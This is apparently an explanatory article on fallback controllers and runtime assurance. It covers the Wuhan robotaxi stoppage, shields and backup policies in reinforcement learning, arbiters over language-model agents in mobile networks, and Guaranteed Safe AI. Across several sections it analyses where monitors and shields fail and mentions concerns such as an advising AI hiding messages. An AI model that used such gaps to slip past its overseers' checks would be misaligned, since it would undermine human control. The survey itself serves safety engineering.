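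Reports differ on how well the emergency call worked. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) reports that it failed in some cars and that other vehicles rear-ended stationary robotaxis. A passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) waited ten minutes for staff, then pressed the emergency button and reached an employee within seconds. The employee blamed a network fault and let the passenger get out.

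So many cars stopping together is strong evidence of a shared cause. If each of 1,000 cars stopped independently about once in 1,000 hours, one car would stop in an average hour, and 100 would almost never stop in the same hour. But the timing does not identify the cause. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily thought that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published in July, states that the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, but gives no source.

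If the commentary is right, each car stopped as its designers intended when it lost its connection, but the same loss cut it off from the remote staff who could have moved it. Each car's minimal risk condition would then have depended on help that the fault had made unavailable.

Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it was investigating and would publish its findings. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. The lost connection remains an inference until investigators publish evidence.

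Chinese regulators acted before the stoppage had been publicly explained. Baidu had suspended its Wuhan service the day after it happened. In July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that robotaxis were authorised again in China after a suspension of several months. In August, people in some of Wuhan's outer districts could book Baidu's cars again.

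The final draft of a mandatory national standard, completed in June, covers lost connections. According to 凤凰网科技, if communication is unreliable or remote help fails, the car must respond reasonably by itself and may not leave the problem to remote staff. A car that stops in a traffic lane when it loses contact is already acting by itself, so the rule would remove the dependence on a connection only if regulators do not accept such a stop as reasonable.

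### What separation can and cannot buy

Separating parts of a system removes a common cause of failure only if the cause lies in those parts. A second computer protects against a frozen operating system, and a second brake protects against a broken one. Neither helps if the fallback's model of the machine and the road is wrong, and the main controller may use the same model. Engineers also can't separate cars from the city they share, where an earthquake may damage roads, cut connections and overload remote staff all at once.

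The remaining shared causes limit how reliable a fallback can be. If a machine needs its fallback with a probability of 0.01 per hour and must meet commercial aviation's limit of one dangerous failure in a billion hours, the fallback can fail, for any reason, in only one emergency in ten million. Engineers cannot measure a failure rate that low, so they have to argue from the design that no plausible event disables both the main controller and the fallback.

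Every added part can fail. Suppose each car has a separate safety computer that breaks down once in 10,000 hours, and the car stops whenever this happens. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day averages one extra stop a day, and some of these stops will be in dangerous places. A hypervisor avoids the second computer but takes engineering time and computing power. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the safe side needed two processor cores, and the team had to divide the ports for sensors, motors and internet access between the two sides, which made testing harder.

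Engineers can save hardware by having existing units back each other up. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* describes a prototype in which a unit with a different task takes over a simplified version of a failed unit's work. The prototype detected the failure, started the substitute and restored the stored data within 5 milliseconds. The control cycle was 4 milliseconds, so the machine has to tolerate a short gap in its commands. The substitute also needs enough spare capacity for the extra work in an emergency, when its own task may be most demanding.

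Engineers can test whether a separation works in practice by deliberately causing failures. They can crash the main controller's operating system while the rover is moving at full speed, or disconnect 100 empty robotaxis at once on a closed site and count how many clear the lane without help. Such tests cover only the causes that somebody has thought of, but unlike routine checks on a healthy machine, they measure how often the fallback fails when it is needed.

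## Backup policies and shields in reinforcement learning

A shield plays the same role for a reinforcement learning agent as the monitor does in a Simplex system, but its fallback is harder to obtain. Engineers can design a rover's emergency braking from known equations of motion, but they often use reinforcement learning because nobody has a good model of the environment. In those cases, the shield and the backup policy must also be learned from data, and both are least reliable early in training, when the agent makes most of its mistakes.

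### Computing a shield from a known model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). They used reactive synthesis, in which a program constructs a controller from a formal rule instead of checking one that a person has written. The program needs a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, called a safety abstraction, which lists the states that can follow each action but needs no probabilities.

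The program starts with the set W₀ of all states in which no rule is broken, and shrinks it step by step:

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ that have at least one action whose possible next states all lie in Wₖ.

When the set stops shrinking, every state left in it has at least one action that is certain to keep the system in the set. The shield allows only such actions, and they serve as the fallback. The final set is the model's viability kernel, the states from which some controller can avoid danger forever.

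Some rules depend on the past. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine that has picked up a diver must return to the surface within 30 steps. The submarine's position alone does not show how many steps remain. For such rules, designers pair each environment state with the state of a small automaton, here essentially a step counter, and compute the shield over the pairs.

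Suppose a robot moves along a row of four cells and can go left, stay or go right in each step. Cell 4 is a pit. Cell 3 is icy, so any action the robot takes there may end with it slipping into the pit. The program therefore removes cell 3 in its first pass. The second pass removes nothing, since a robot in cell 2 can stay or go left. The shield allows all three actions in cell 1, only "left" and "stay" in cell 2, and no action in cell 3.

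Alshiekh and colleagues described two ways to connect a shield to an agent. The shield can mask unsafe actions beforehand, so that a robot in cell 2 chooses only between "left" and "stay". Or it can let the agent propose any action and replace an unsafe one, such as "right", with a safe one. Masking suits methods such as Q-learning, which scores every action in every state and can pick the highest-scoring action that the shield allows. Replacement works with any agent, because the only thing the shield needs from the agent is the proposed action. It also suits continuous commands such as steering angles, which are hard to list. But the designer must then decide what the agent should learn from an action that it proposed and did not take.

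### States with no allowed action

If the model is right and the robot starts in cell 1 or 2, it never reaches cell 3. It can still be in cell 3 if it starts there, or if the floor in cell 2 is also slippery. The synthesis program specifies no action for such a state, so the programmer has to choose one.

Probabilities make a sensible choice possible. Suppose the robot slips with probability 0.1 in each step that begins on the ice. For each action, the table shows the chance that the robot never falls if it acts as safely as possible afterwards.

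| Action in cell 3 | Chance of never falling |
|---|---|
| Left | 0.90 |
| Stay | 0.81 |
| Right | 0 |

A probabilistic shield allows an action if this chance is at least 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set θ to 0.05 and look 100 steps ahead. When no action reaches 0.95, as in cell 3, their shield allows every action whose chance is within 0.01 of the best. In cell 3, that leaves only "left". This rule always returns an action, but it no longer keeps the risk to at most 5 per cent.

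In the experiments, the shield usually used this emergency rule at first. It learns its probabilities from the agent's experience, and until its first update, after 1,000 episodes, it rated almost every action too dangerous. In a simulation of an aircraft avoiding another that changes altitude at random, the shield continued to use the emergency rule most of the time.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) applies its shield only inside a certified set of states. If the agent leaves the set, the run is ended or reset. This is always possible in a simulator, but a deployed robot can't be reset, so the method gives it no fallback outside the set.

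A shield that checks each action separately can also let small risks add up. With θ at 0.15, the robot in cell 2 may step onto the ice, because it has a 90 per cent chance of getting back. If it gets back, it may go again. Over ten such trips, it has a 65 per cent chance of falling into the pit, even though the shield allows every action. Brorholt and colleagues accept this weakness to keep the computation manageable.

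The remedy is a risk budget that shrinks as the agent uses it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an initial limit on its total probability of breaking the rule. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the expected value of these budgets may not exceed its current budget. The pit needs a budget of 1, and each trip carries a 0.1 chance of falling in. If the robot begins its first trip with a budget of 0.15, it returns to cell 2 with a budget v for which 0.1 × 1 + 0.9v = 0.15, so v is about 0.056. A second trip needs 0.1, so the robot must choose at random whether to go, with a probability of at most about 56 per cent.

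This design also ensures, within its model, that the shield always leaves at least one action available. The shield never gives a state less budget than β, an upper bound on the risk that remains there under the safest policy. The designers compute β so that every state has at least one action after which the expected β is no higher than before, and that action always fits the budget. The guarantee holds only if β in the starting state is within the overall limit, which corresponds to starting in a recoverable state.

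Budgets make learning harder because the agent must learn how to divide them as well as how to act. Goodall and Belardinelli compared a shield that uses budgets with their own simpler rule, and gave both methods the true probabilities. The simpler rule earned a higher return in all four environments, such as 26.3 compared with 19.0 in a grid world called Colour Bomb.

A shield can also fail because its lookahead is too short. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' environments, the agent chooses at the start between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but may lead to an unsafe state. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1 per cent of episodes, the same as without a shield. With 100 steps or more, it was never unsafe, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

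### Building a shield from data

If nobody knows the transition probabilities, the simplest approach is to estimate each one by its observed frequency. A robot that has crossed the ice ten times without slipping then has an estimated slip risk of zero, but the 95 per cent confidence interval reaches up to 31 per cent. After 1,000 trips without a slip, it reaches only 0.4 per cent.

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues has an interval of this kind for every transition and uses the worst probabilities within those intervals. The team proves that if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy the shield allows meets the safety limit. The intervals must be wider than in the ice example because all of them have to be right at once. Data alone can't show that a transition never happens, so the team assumes that engineers know either which transitions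 are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition.

The team tested the shield in two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The robust shields met the safety limit, and as the number of samples increased, their agents' rewards approached those earned under a shield with the true model. Shields built from observed frequencies often failed to meet the limit at small and moderate sample sizes, although their agents often earned higher rewards. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes per training run, so one failure changes it by almost 7 percentage points.

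With too few samples, the team could not build a robust shield because the worst-case risk at the start already exceeded the limit. This failure is useful because engineers discover it before the agent moves. But the method also needs samples of dangerous actions. The team collected them with a simulator that can try every action in every state. Where no such simulator exists, somebody has to collect the data without this shield.

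Hashimoto and colleagues start from a small shield and enlarge it. Their method looks for a probabilistic controlled invariant set, a set of states where the agent can remain for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The method begins with the whole safe region and uses data to estimate, for each state, the probability that the agent can remain in the region. It subtracts a margin for statistical error, removes the states whose estimates are too low, and repeats until nothing changes. The estimates require the transition probabilities to be linear in features that the engineers know in advance.

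A set that looks safe in the data used to choose it may do so by chance, so Hashimoto and colleagues test each candidate on fresh data and keep the old shield if the candidate fails. The method therefore depends on the first shield, but it has no procedure for producing one. It assumes a non-empty initial set and a list of safe actions for every state in that set. The guarantee also covers only N steps. If N is 1 and ε is 0.01, the guaranteed chance of remaining in the set for 100 steps is 37 per cent.

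The shield was tested on a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It raised the number of training runs that stayed within the limits on position and speed throughout from 9 of 30 to all 30. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 of 30 with a neural network trained by Q-learning, but fell from 23 to 20 of 30 with the simpler SARSA method. Building up momentum takes the car close to the limits, where the shield restricts it most. The car's equations contain no randomness, so the experiment does not test how well the shield works under random disturbances.

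Brorholt and colleagues do without an initial safe set and let the shield and the agent improve together. Their method assumes that the possible transitions are known and estimates their probabilities as the agent explores. A cautious shield blocks actions for which it has little data, which prevents it from collecting more. In 5 per cent of steps, the agent therefore picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. These steps are unshielded, which may be tolerable for a wheeled robot in an empty hall but not for an aircraft.

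Even with this exploration, caution did not always make the final policy safer. In the aircraft simulation, the agent soon found an imperfect route and collected most of its data along it. The route then looked safer than unexplored alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it. Updating the shield more often made this worse. With updates every 250 episodes, 12.9 per cent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0 per cent with updates every 2,000 episodes.

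The shield helped far more in a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. Without a shield, 99.2 per cent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, about 4 per cent were unsafe, similar to the 4.5 per cent with a shield given the true probabilities. However, the agent earned a reward of only 8.3 with the adaptive shield, compared with 19.9 with the other shield. All these figures are averages over 100 repetitions.

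### Backups that learn alongside the task

The shields described so far compute their safe actions from a model. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021) trains a backup policy instead. One policy learns the task, and a recovery policy learns to avoid violating safety constraints. A learned function called the safety critic estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead of the task policy. The designers train the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations before the task begins, so that the backup has some skill from the start.

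RECREG, the method of Goodall and Belardinelli, also trains two policies, but it estimates the risk if the agent takes the proposed action once and the backup then takes over for good. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, the critic in Recovery RL instead estimates the risk of the combined behaviour, in which the task policy continues to act whenever it is allowed to. Suppose the robot in cell 2 proposes to stay. Staying is safe if the backup takes over next, so RECREG allows it. If the task policy is likely to step onto the ice soon afterwards, the combined risk may be above the threshold, and Recovery RL then blocks a harmless action. RECREG uses the same test as a Simplex monitor, so both allow fewer actions when the backup is worse.

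RECREG divides an overall risk limit ε into an allowance εₜ for each step. The shield accepts an action a in state s if

P(violation | a now, backup afterwards) < εₜ.

Under Goodall and Belardinelli's safety theorem, the chance of ever breaking the rule is at most ε if the backup keeps the risk below ε from every starting state and the shield tests this condition correctly. The backup does not have to be optimal, and the task policy can be anything.

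That limit is too low because the allowances leave out the risk from the backup's own actions. For example, if ε = 0.1, each of two steps has an allowance of 0.05. In the first step, every action leads to a crash with probability 0.099, so the shield rejects the agent's proposal, but the backup's action carries the same risk. If the agent survives, it proposes a shortcut with a risk of 0.049, which the shield accepts. The total risk is 0.099 + 0.901 × 0.049, or about 0.143. Adding the backup's risk to the allowances gives a correct limit of 2ε. The method is still sound, but engineers who must keep the risk within 1 per cent would need to set ε to 0.5 per cent.

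Evaluating the test correctly is the hard part, and RECREG has three versions that rely on different amounts of knowledge to do it. The first uses the true transition probabilities and is safe from the first step of training onward. The second estimates the probabilities by counting transitions. Its guarantee requires the agent to have tried every action in every state a minimum number of times, and that minimum is enormous even for small problems. With 100 states, a lookahead of 10 steps and a permitted error of 0.01, the formula in the proof gives more than 100 million tries of each action in each state.

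The third version learns the risk directly, without a model. Its guarantee holds only in the limit, after the agent has tried every action in every state infinitely often, including the actions that the shield exists to prevent. The proof also starts the backup's cost estimates at zero, so at first the backup treats every action as harmless. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the shield can let unsafe actions through early in training. Brorholt and colleagues' shield, by contrast, treats almost every action as dangerous during this period.

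The missing knowledge led to worse results in a small version of Pacman, in which at least 99 per cent of episodes should be safe.

| Version of RECREG | Share of safe episodes | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Probabilities learned by counting | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| No model | 89.4% | 0.912 |

The count-based version came close to the target mainly because it hardly played. The model-free version played well, but more than one in ten of its episodes were still unsafe at the end of training. By the averages in Goodall and Belardinelli's tables, each of the two learning versions of RECREG reached its safety target in five of nine environments, although they write that RECREG does so in almost all cases. Apart from Pacman, the shortfalls were small, at most 2.3 percentage points.

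The paper's case against Recovery RL is stronger in theory than in the reported numbers. Goodall and Belardinelli plot results for Recovery RL and describe its interventions as overly conservative, but they leave it out of their tables. In a harder test, where a simulated robot uses camera images to steer past hazards to a goal, RECREG cut the violation rate from 0.056 to 0.005, and the return fell from 22.2 to 17.3. An earlier shield by the same researchers did about equally well.

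ProSh, from Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, limits the average cost that the agent accumulates instead of the probability of a violation. A backup critic estimates the lowest total cost still achievable after each action. The agent proposes a probability for each action, and the shield mixes in the safest action until the expected cost fits the remaining budget. Suppose a risky action costs 1, a safe one costs nothing, and the budget is 0.5. If the agent proposes the risky action with probability 0.8, the shield gives the safe action an extra weight of

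λ = (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0) = 0.375.

The agent then takes the risky action with probability 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which uses the budget exactly. This meets a limit on average cost, but such a limit would be inadequate if the cost of 1 stood for a death. If even the safest action has an estimated cost above the budget, no mixture of actions can stay within it. ProSh then takes the action that the critic rates safest and assigns it the whole remaining budget.

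The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the backup critic. If Δ is its largest error in any state and γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight, the expected cost is at most

starting budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.05 adds 10 to the limit, which is as much as the entire budget in four of ProSh's six test tasks. The error must also be small in states that the agent has hardly visited, where nobody can measure it during training. Engineers can therefore use the theorem to work out how accurate the critic must be, but not to check whether it is that accurate.

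In practice, ProSh did better than this calculation suggests. In two tasks where a simulated robot must run fast without exceeding a speed limit, the cost stayed within budget throughout training. In two tasks where a robot circles inside a boundary, it stayed within budget after a short initial period. In the last two, where a robot must reach a goal past hazards, the average cost was roughly within the budget of 5, but the spread across the three training runs extended above it. The only method that was safe in both of these last tasks earned almost no reward.

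### What an agent learns under a shield

When a shield replaces an action, the designer must choose what the training program records. Suppose the robot in cell 2 proposes "right" and the shield makes it stay.

If the program records the proposed action, the agent learns that "right" in cell 2 leads back to cell 2 and does no harm. Recovery RL uses this approach, treating the intervention as part of the environment. The record is accurate only while the shield is in place, so if the shield is removed, the same policy takes the agent onto the ice.

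If the program records the executed action, the agent learns correctly about staying but learns nothing about going right. If "right" already had a high score, it keeps that score, and the agent may keep proposing it. Hashimoto and colleagues record executed actions, which suits Q-learning because it can learn from actions that something else chose. Methods that adjust the policy directly usually assume that the policy chose the recorded action, so a substituted action can mislead them.

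Penalizing each intervention discourages the agent from proposing the actions that trigger it. The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains its network with such penalties. RECREG uses a milder form, recording both the rejected action and its replacement and giving the rejected one a value of zero. This works only if no reward is negative. Otherwise every allowed action might have a value below zero, and the agent would prefer the rejected one.

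The effect of penalties depends on the quality of the shield. If a poor early shield blocks safe actions, the agent learns to avoid them and may take a long time to recover. Changes to the shield also disturb what the agent has learned. In three of Brorholt and colleagues' five environments, the reward dropped after the shield was updated because the agent in effect faced a new environment. The reward recovered only as the policy adapted.

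In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap, Johnson and Hobbs examined whether agents come to depend on runtime assurance. They trained agents with and without it to balance a pendulum and dock a simulated spacecraft, then tested them with it switched off. Some agents had come to depend on it and were no longer safe. This happened more often with a method that learns only from its current policy's actions than with one that reuses older experience. Overall, penalising unsafe behaviour worked better than using runtime assurance during training. Where exploration had to be safe, the best option was to keep runtime assurance and penalise the agent each time runtime assurance intervened.

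In theory, a policy can safely depend on its shield if the shield always stays on, because the safety proof covers any policy. In practice, this dependence removes a layer of protection. An agent that isn't penalized for interventions will go to the boundary of the safe actions whenever the reward is higher there, and a wrong model or a late switch does the most harm at that boundary. A policy that rarely needs the shield exposes the machine to those errors less often, so engineers should measure how often the shield intervenes and test in a simulator how the policy behaves without it.

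## Fallbacks for controllers built on language models

The main controller can also be a language model working as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by calling other software. It might change a network's settings, answer customers or pay invoices. It may be too slow for the task. *Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a call to a commercial model typically takes less than a second, which is fast enough for decisions made once a minute, but some network control loops repeat every 10 milliseconds. The agent's possible actions are too varied to list in advance. There is also no agreed model that a monitor could use to predict the next state of some things the agent affects, such as a customer's trust.

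The five conditions still apply, but something else has to replace the brakes and braking distance. The table compares the rover with a hypothetical agent that pays a company's invoices.

| Condition | Rover | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| The system stays where the fallback works | It is far enough from the wall to stop | Staff can still cancel any wrong payment |
| The switch comes in time | The brakes act before the margin is gone | The check ends before the bank sends the money |
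| Switching does no harm | The wheels do not slip | No task stays half done, such as a refund recorded but not paid |
| The final state can last | The rover stands still | The agent pays nothing, which works until bills fall due |
| Nothing disables the fallback | The fallback has its own computer and brake | Staff can block payments even if the agent's computer fails |

The best-tested designs come from mobile networks, where most of these parts exist. The state consists of measurements such as signal strength and queue length, the limits are numbers, and operators can reverse many changes.

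### An arbiter between the agents and the network

Agents from several vendors may control the same base stations, one to save energy and another to keep data rates high. *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts an arbiter between the agents and the network. Agents can submit only targets, such as a data rate for certain users, not commands, and the arbiter calculates how much power and spectrum each user gets. Its allocations always stay within the equipment's physical limits and follow the operator's rules, which include a minimum data rate for protected users. If targets conflict, the arbiter satisfies those with the highest priority first.

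A faulty agent can therefore waste capacity but cannot push the network outside its limits. In return, the agent has much less freedom than the main controller in a Simplex design.

The arbiter uses each agent's latest request and never waits for a language model. In the tests, a request stayed valid for two control cycles. If the arbiter's own calculation is late, the arbiter discards the result and uses a setting it has already checked. This is usually the previous setting, if it still meets every limit under current conditions. Otherwise the arbiter uses a baseline, which is the setting with the lowest transmission power that meets the limits.

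The safety proof assumes that such a baseline exists in every cycle, but one does not always exist. Suppose a lorry blocks a protected user's signal, and the user suddenly needs 70 per cent of a piece of spectrum instead of 30. If the operator's rules let a share change by at most 25 percentage points per cycle, as in the tests, no setting may satisfy every rule in the next cycle. Xia and colleagues excluded simulated networks in which the minimum rate was physically impossible to achieve, so their results do not show what happens when no safe setting exists.

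The arbiter was also tested over a live radio link, with a 5G base station, four devices and a control cycle of 0.1 seconds. The agents were scripts with injected errors, and the arbiter controlled only spectrum, not power. Its calculation took a median of 13.3 milliseconds. It missed the deadline in 58 of 540 cycles and finished without a verified result in another 33. The arbiter used a checked fallback in all 91 cases, about one cycle in six, and the network stayed within its limits throughout. A simpler method, which only trimmed the agents' requests to the physical limits, left the protected user below the minimum rate in up to 9.4 per cent of cycles.

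Larger networks need the fallback more often. In a simulation with six cells and 30 users, the arbiter had a new, fully optimised result in only 71 per cent of cycles, even though each cycle lasted one second.

Real language models took part only in simulations, which tested how well they correct unrealistic requests. After each round, the arbiter reported how far it had missed each target and which limits had prevented it from meeting them. With these reports, an agent based on ChatGPT-5.6 had an unmet target in 24 per cent of rounds, compared with 79 per cent when it learned only whether the target had been met and 99 per cent without feedback. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 improved by a similar amount. Better requests make the network more useful, but are not needed to keep it safe.

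### Delayed effects and late answers

Agents can destabilise a network even if each works correctly. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, one agent increases the capacity reserved for users who need fast responses. Another treats the spare capacity as waste and cuts the total to save energy, which can slow the responses again. Both agents act on old measurements because the control loop takes about 7 seconds. The arbiter therefore applies a dwell time of 8 seconds to each setting, so agents can measure the effect of one change before making the next. It also rejects changes that are too small to matter or that would break a limit.

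The arbiter reduced the swings in total capacity from 8.4 to 0.4 of the 51 resource blocks into which the base station divides its spectrum. Users of a second service received too little data in 0.3 per cent of measurement periods, compared with 40.2 per cent without the arbiter. However, only 11 of the 548 rejections were due to the dwell time. The arbiter rejected the other 537 changes because the total would have been smaller than the shares already promised to users. The experiment also used simple rule-based agents and a simulated radio link, so it does not test the varied behaviour of a language model.

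A fixed dwell time can block an urgent correction for up to 8 seconds. He and colleagues also use a dwell time, but allow an earlier reversal if a strict safety check requires it.

In one network-control design, a language model sets capacity budgets about once a minute, and faster controllers without a language model handle all other decisions. If the language model times out, the fast controllers continue with the last validated plan. Black-Box Simplex also falls back on a stored plan, but that plan has been checked to remain safe indefinitely. The network plan was validated only for earlier traffic, so the fast controllers have to detect when it no longer fits, using their own checks on risk and resource use.

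He and colleagues report no test of a timeout. In their simulation of 12 cells and 20 users, adding the language model reduced resource use by an average of 8.8 per cent, but this performance gain is not evidence about the fallback.

### When delaying or rejecting does harm

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* proposes a runtime assurance layer for all the agents in a network. The layer would accept, modify, delay or reject each action, or roll it back afterwards. It would record the assumptions behind an action and check them again before the action takes effect. For example, an energy-saving agent may propose switching off a radio carrier because traffic is low. If another agent then predicts a surge, the layer could keep the carrier on at reduced power. The paper includes no experiments.

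Delaying or rejecting an action is safe only if waiting does no harm. Suppose a language model manages a vaccine store at 4 °C. The compressor fails, the temperature rises by half a degree per minute, and the vaccines spoil at 8 °C. The model proposes to start a spare compressor, but approval takes ten minutes and the vaccines spoil after eight. They would also spoil if the proposal were rejected.

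The monitor therefore has to treat doing nothing as a command and predict its result, as it would for any other command. A delay is acceptable only if the store will stay cold enough for longer than the decision takes, just as a stopped car must stay safe until help arrives. Otherwise, the fallback has to act. Here, a thermostat that starts the spare compressor at 6 °C would be enough.

Network tests provide weak evidence that rejection can worsen performance. With the arbiter in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, users who needed fast responses missed their target in 92.9 per cent of measurement periods, compared with 82.8 per cent when no agents were running. When the researchers fixed the settings at the values the arbiter had reached, the figure was 87.0 per cent. The settings therefore do not seem to explain the whole difference, and with only five runs per set-up, the cause remains unclear.

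If the proposed layer runs out of time to resolve a conflict between two actions, it would by default reject the one with lower priority and let the other proceed. This avoids a standstill, but the remaining action takes effect before the conflict is resolved. A Simplex monitor would use the fallback's command instead.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Suppose the invoice agent proposes to pay £20,000 to an account number from a forged email. Before the transfer, the fallback is to withhold the payment. Afterwards, no controller can restore the earlier state by itself. The bank may recover the money, but that depends on other people and on whether the recipient has already moved it.

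A Simplex monitor does not usually need to check whether a command is right, because the fallback can correct the result later. The fallback cannot correct an irreversible payment, so if a language model is about to pay a forged invoice, the monitor has to detect the forgery before the money is sent.

Engineers can make some of these actions safer by changing how they work. If every payment waits 24 hours before it leaves the bank, staff have a day to cancel it. Engineers can also limit the loss. Let s be the total that the agent has paid today without human approval, and let the safety rule be

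s ≤ £500.

The fallback stops all payments that lack approval, so s stays the same and the rule still holds. The monitor only has to add the proposed payment to s. This guarantees only a limit on the size of the loss, since the agent could still waste £500 every day. Both measures can also delay an urgent payment. Confidential files have no equivalent of a spending limit, because sending a file once may do all the harm.

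*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* recommends classifying actions in advance by reversibility and preparing a compensating action for those that cannot be reversed directly. Compensation may reduce the harm, but it doesn't restore the earlier state. For example, a company that leaks a patient's medical records cannot make them secret again by paying damages.

### Foundation models in a Simplex design

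*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for cars, drones and robots. Zheng and colleagues want foundation models (large models, including language models, that developers can adapt to many tasks) to contribute to decisions without having unrestricted control of the machine.

In one design, software turns the language model's output into a symbolic world model, an explicit description of objects, positions and relations. A monitor checks this description against safety rules. A shield deals with single unsafe actions, and a verified fallback takes over if the shield is not enough.

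This gives the monitor a state it can read, but the state may be wrong. If the foundation model leaves a pedestrian out of the description, the monitor can work correctly and still approve an action that leads to a collision. A fallback that uses the same description will miss the pedestrian too. Zheng and colleagues want each component to pass on its uncertainty and to output "unknown" when it cannot interpret the scene, so that rising uncertainty can trigger the fallback. But a model that omits a pedestrian but reports low uncertainty would not trigger it. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that trigger thresholds based on tests give no formal guarantee.

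The safety rules are also hard to specify. "Maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until engineers define the conditions and the acceptable uncertainty. A language model can draft a formal rule, and another program can check it for contradictions, but a consistent rule may still misrepresent what people meant. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend starting with tasks whose results a computer can check independently. They regard verifying unrestricted general-purpose models as a long-term challenge that need not delay the use of systems with other safeguards.

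### Guaranteed Safe AI and its backup

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach called Guaranteed Safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks an AI system's outputs against both. Dalrymple also started Safeguarded AI, a research programme on the idea, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

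*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the 2024 proposal, describes a monitor that compares new observations with the world model while the AI system is running. If they disagree in a way that could affect safety, the AI system is switched off or a trustworthy backup takes over. The proposal also suggests approving an AI system for a limited period. Unless the system passes verification again by the end of that period, operations "shut down or transition to a safe mode".

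These plans work only if a safe mode exists, and shutting down the vaccine store is not safe. The monitor raises the alarm because the world model may be wrong. If engineers used the same model to prove the backup safe, that proof becomes doubtful just when the backup takes over, so the backup needs a proof that relies on weaker assumptions.

The co-author cites Black-Box Simplex as a way to make verification easier, because the check on the advanced AI system would need to look only a short time ahead (at least two steps). But someone still has to show that the backup will keep the system safe after that, which requires a safety rule and an adequate model.

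Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for complex physical and social settings. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful models with sound error bounds are feasible. Hatfield-Dodds supports runtime monitoring but argues that a real guarantee would make it pointless. Another commenter asks how anyone could soundly model human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

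The objection about monitoring is the weaker one, because a guarantee can be valid and still depend on a model, and the monitor tests whether that model fits.

The co-author replies that a physical model can be sound without being exact. For example, it may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The co-author also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. This approximation has no certified error bound, so the co-author suggests a monitor that switches to a backup controller if real data differ from its predictions.

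The robot is better evidence that approximations can be useful than that guarantees are possible. If the approximation fails, the robot loses a point and the game continues. An AI system that advises people could do lasting harm before any measurement shows that the model of their behaviour was wrong.

The co-author does not offer a model of human psychology. One response to a concern about hidden messages is to accept an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is correct and that no other answer is possible. The AI system could then only give that answer or decline, which limits its influence to one bit. This could suit a mathematical problem with a single solution, but most advice has no unique correct answer. The commenter who asked about psychology asks what share of economically valuable work AI systems could still do if they were limited to such tasks.
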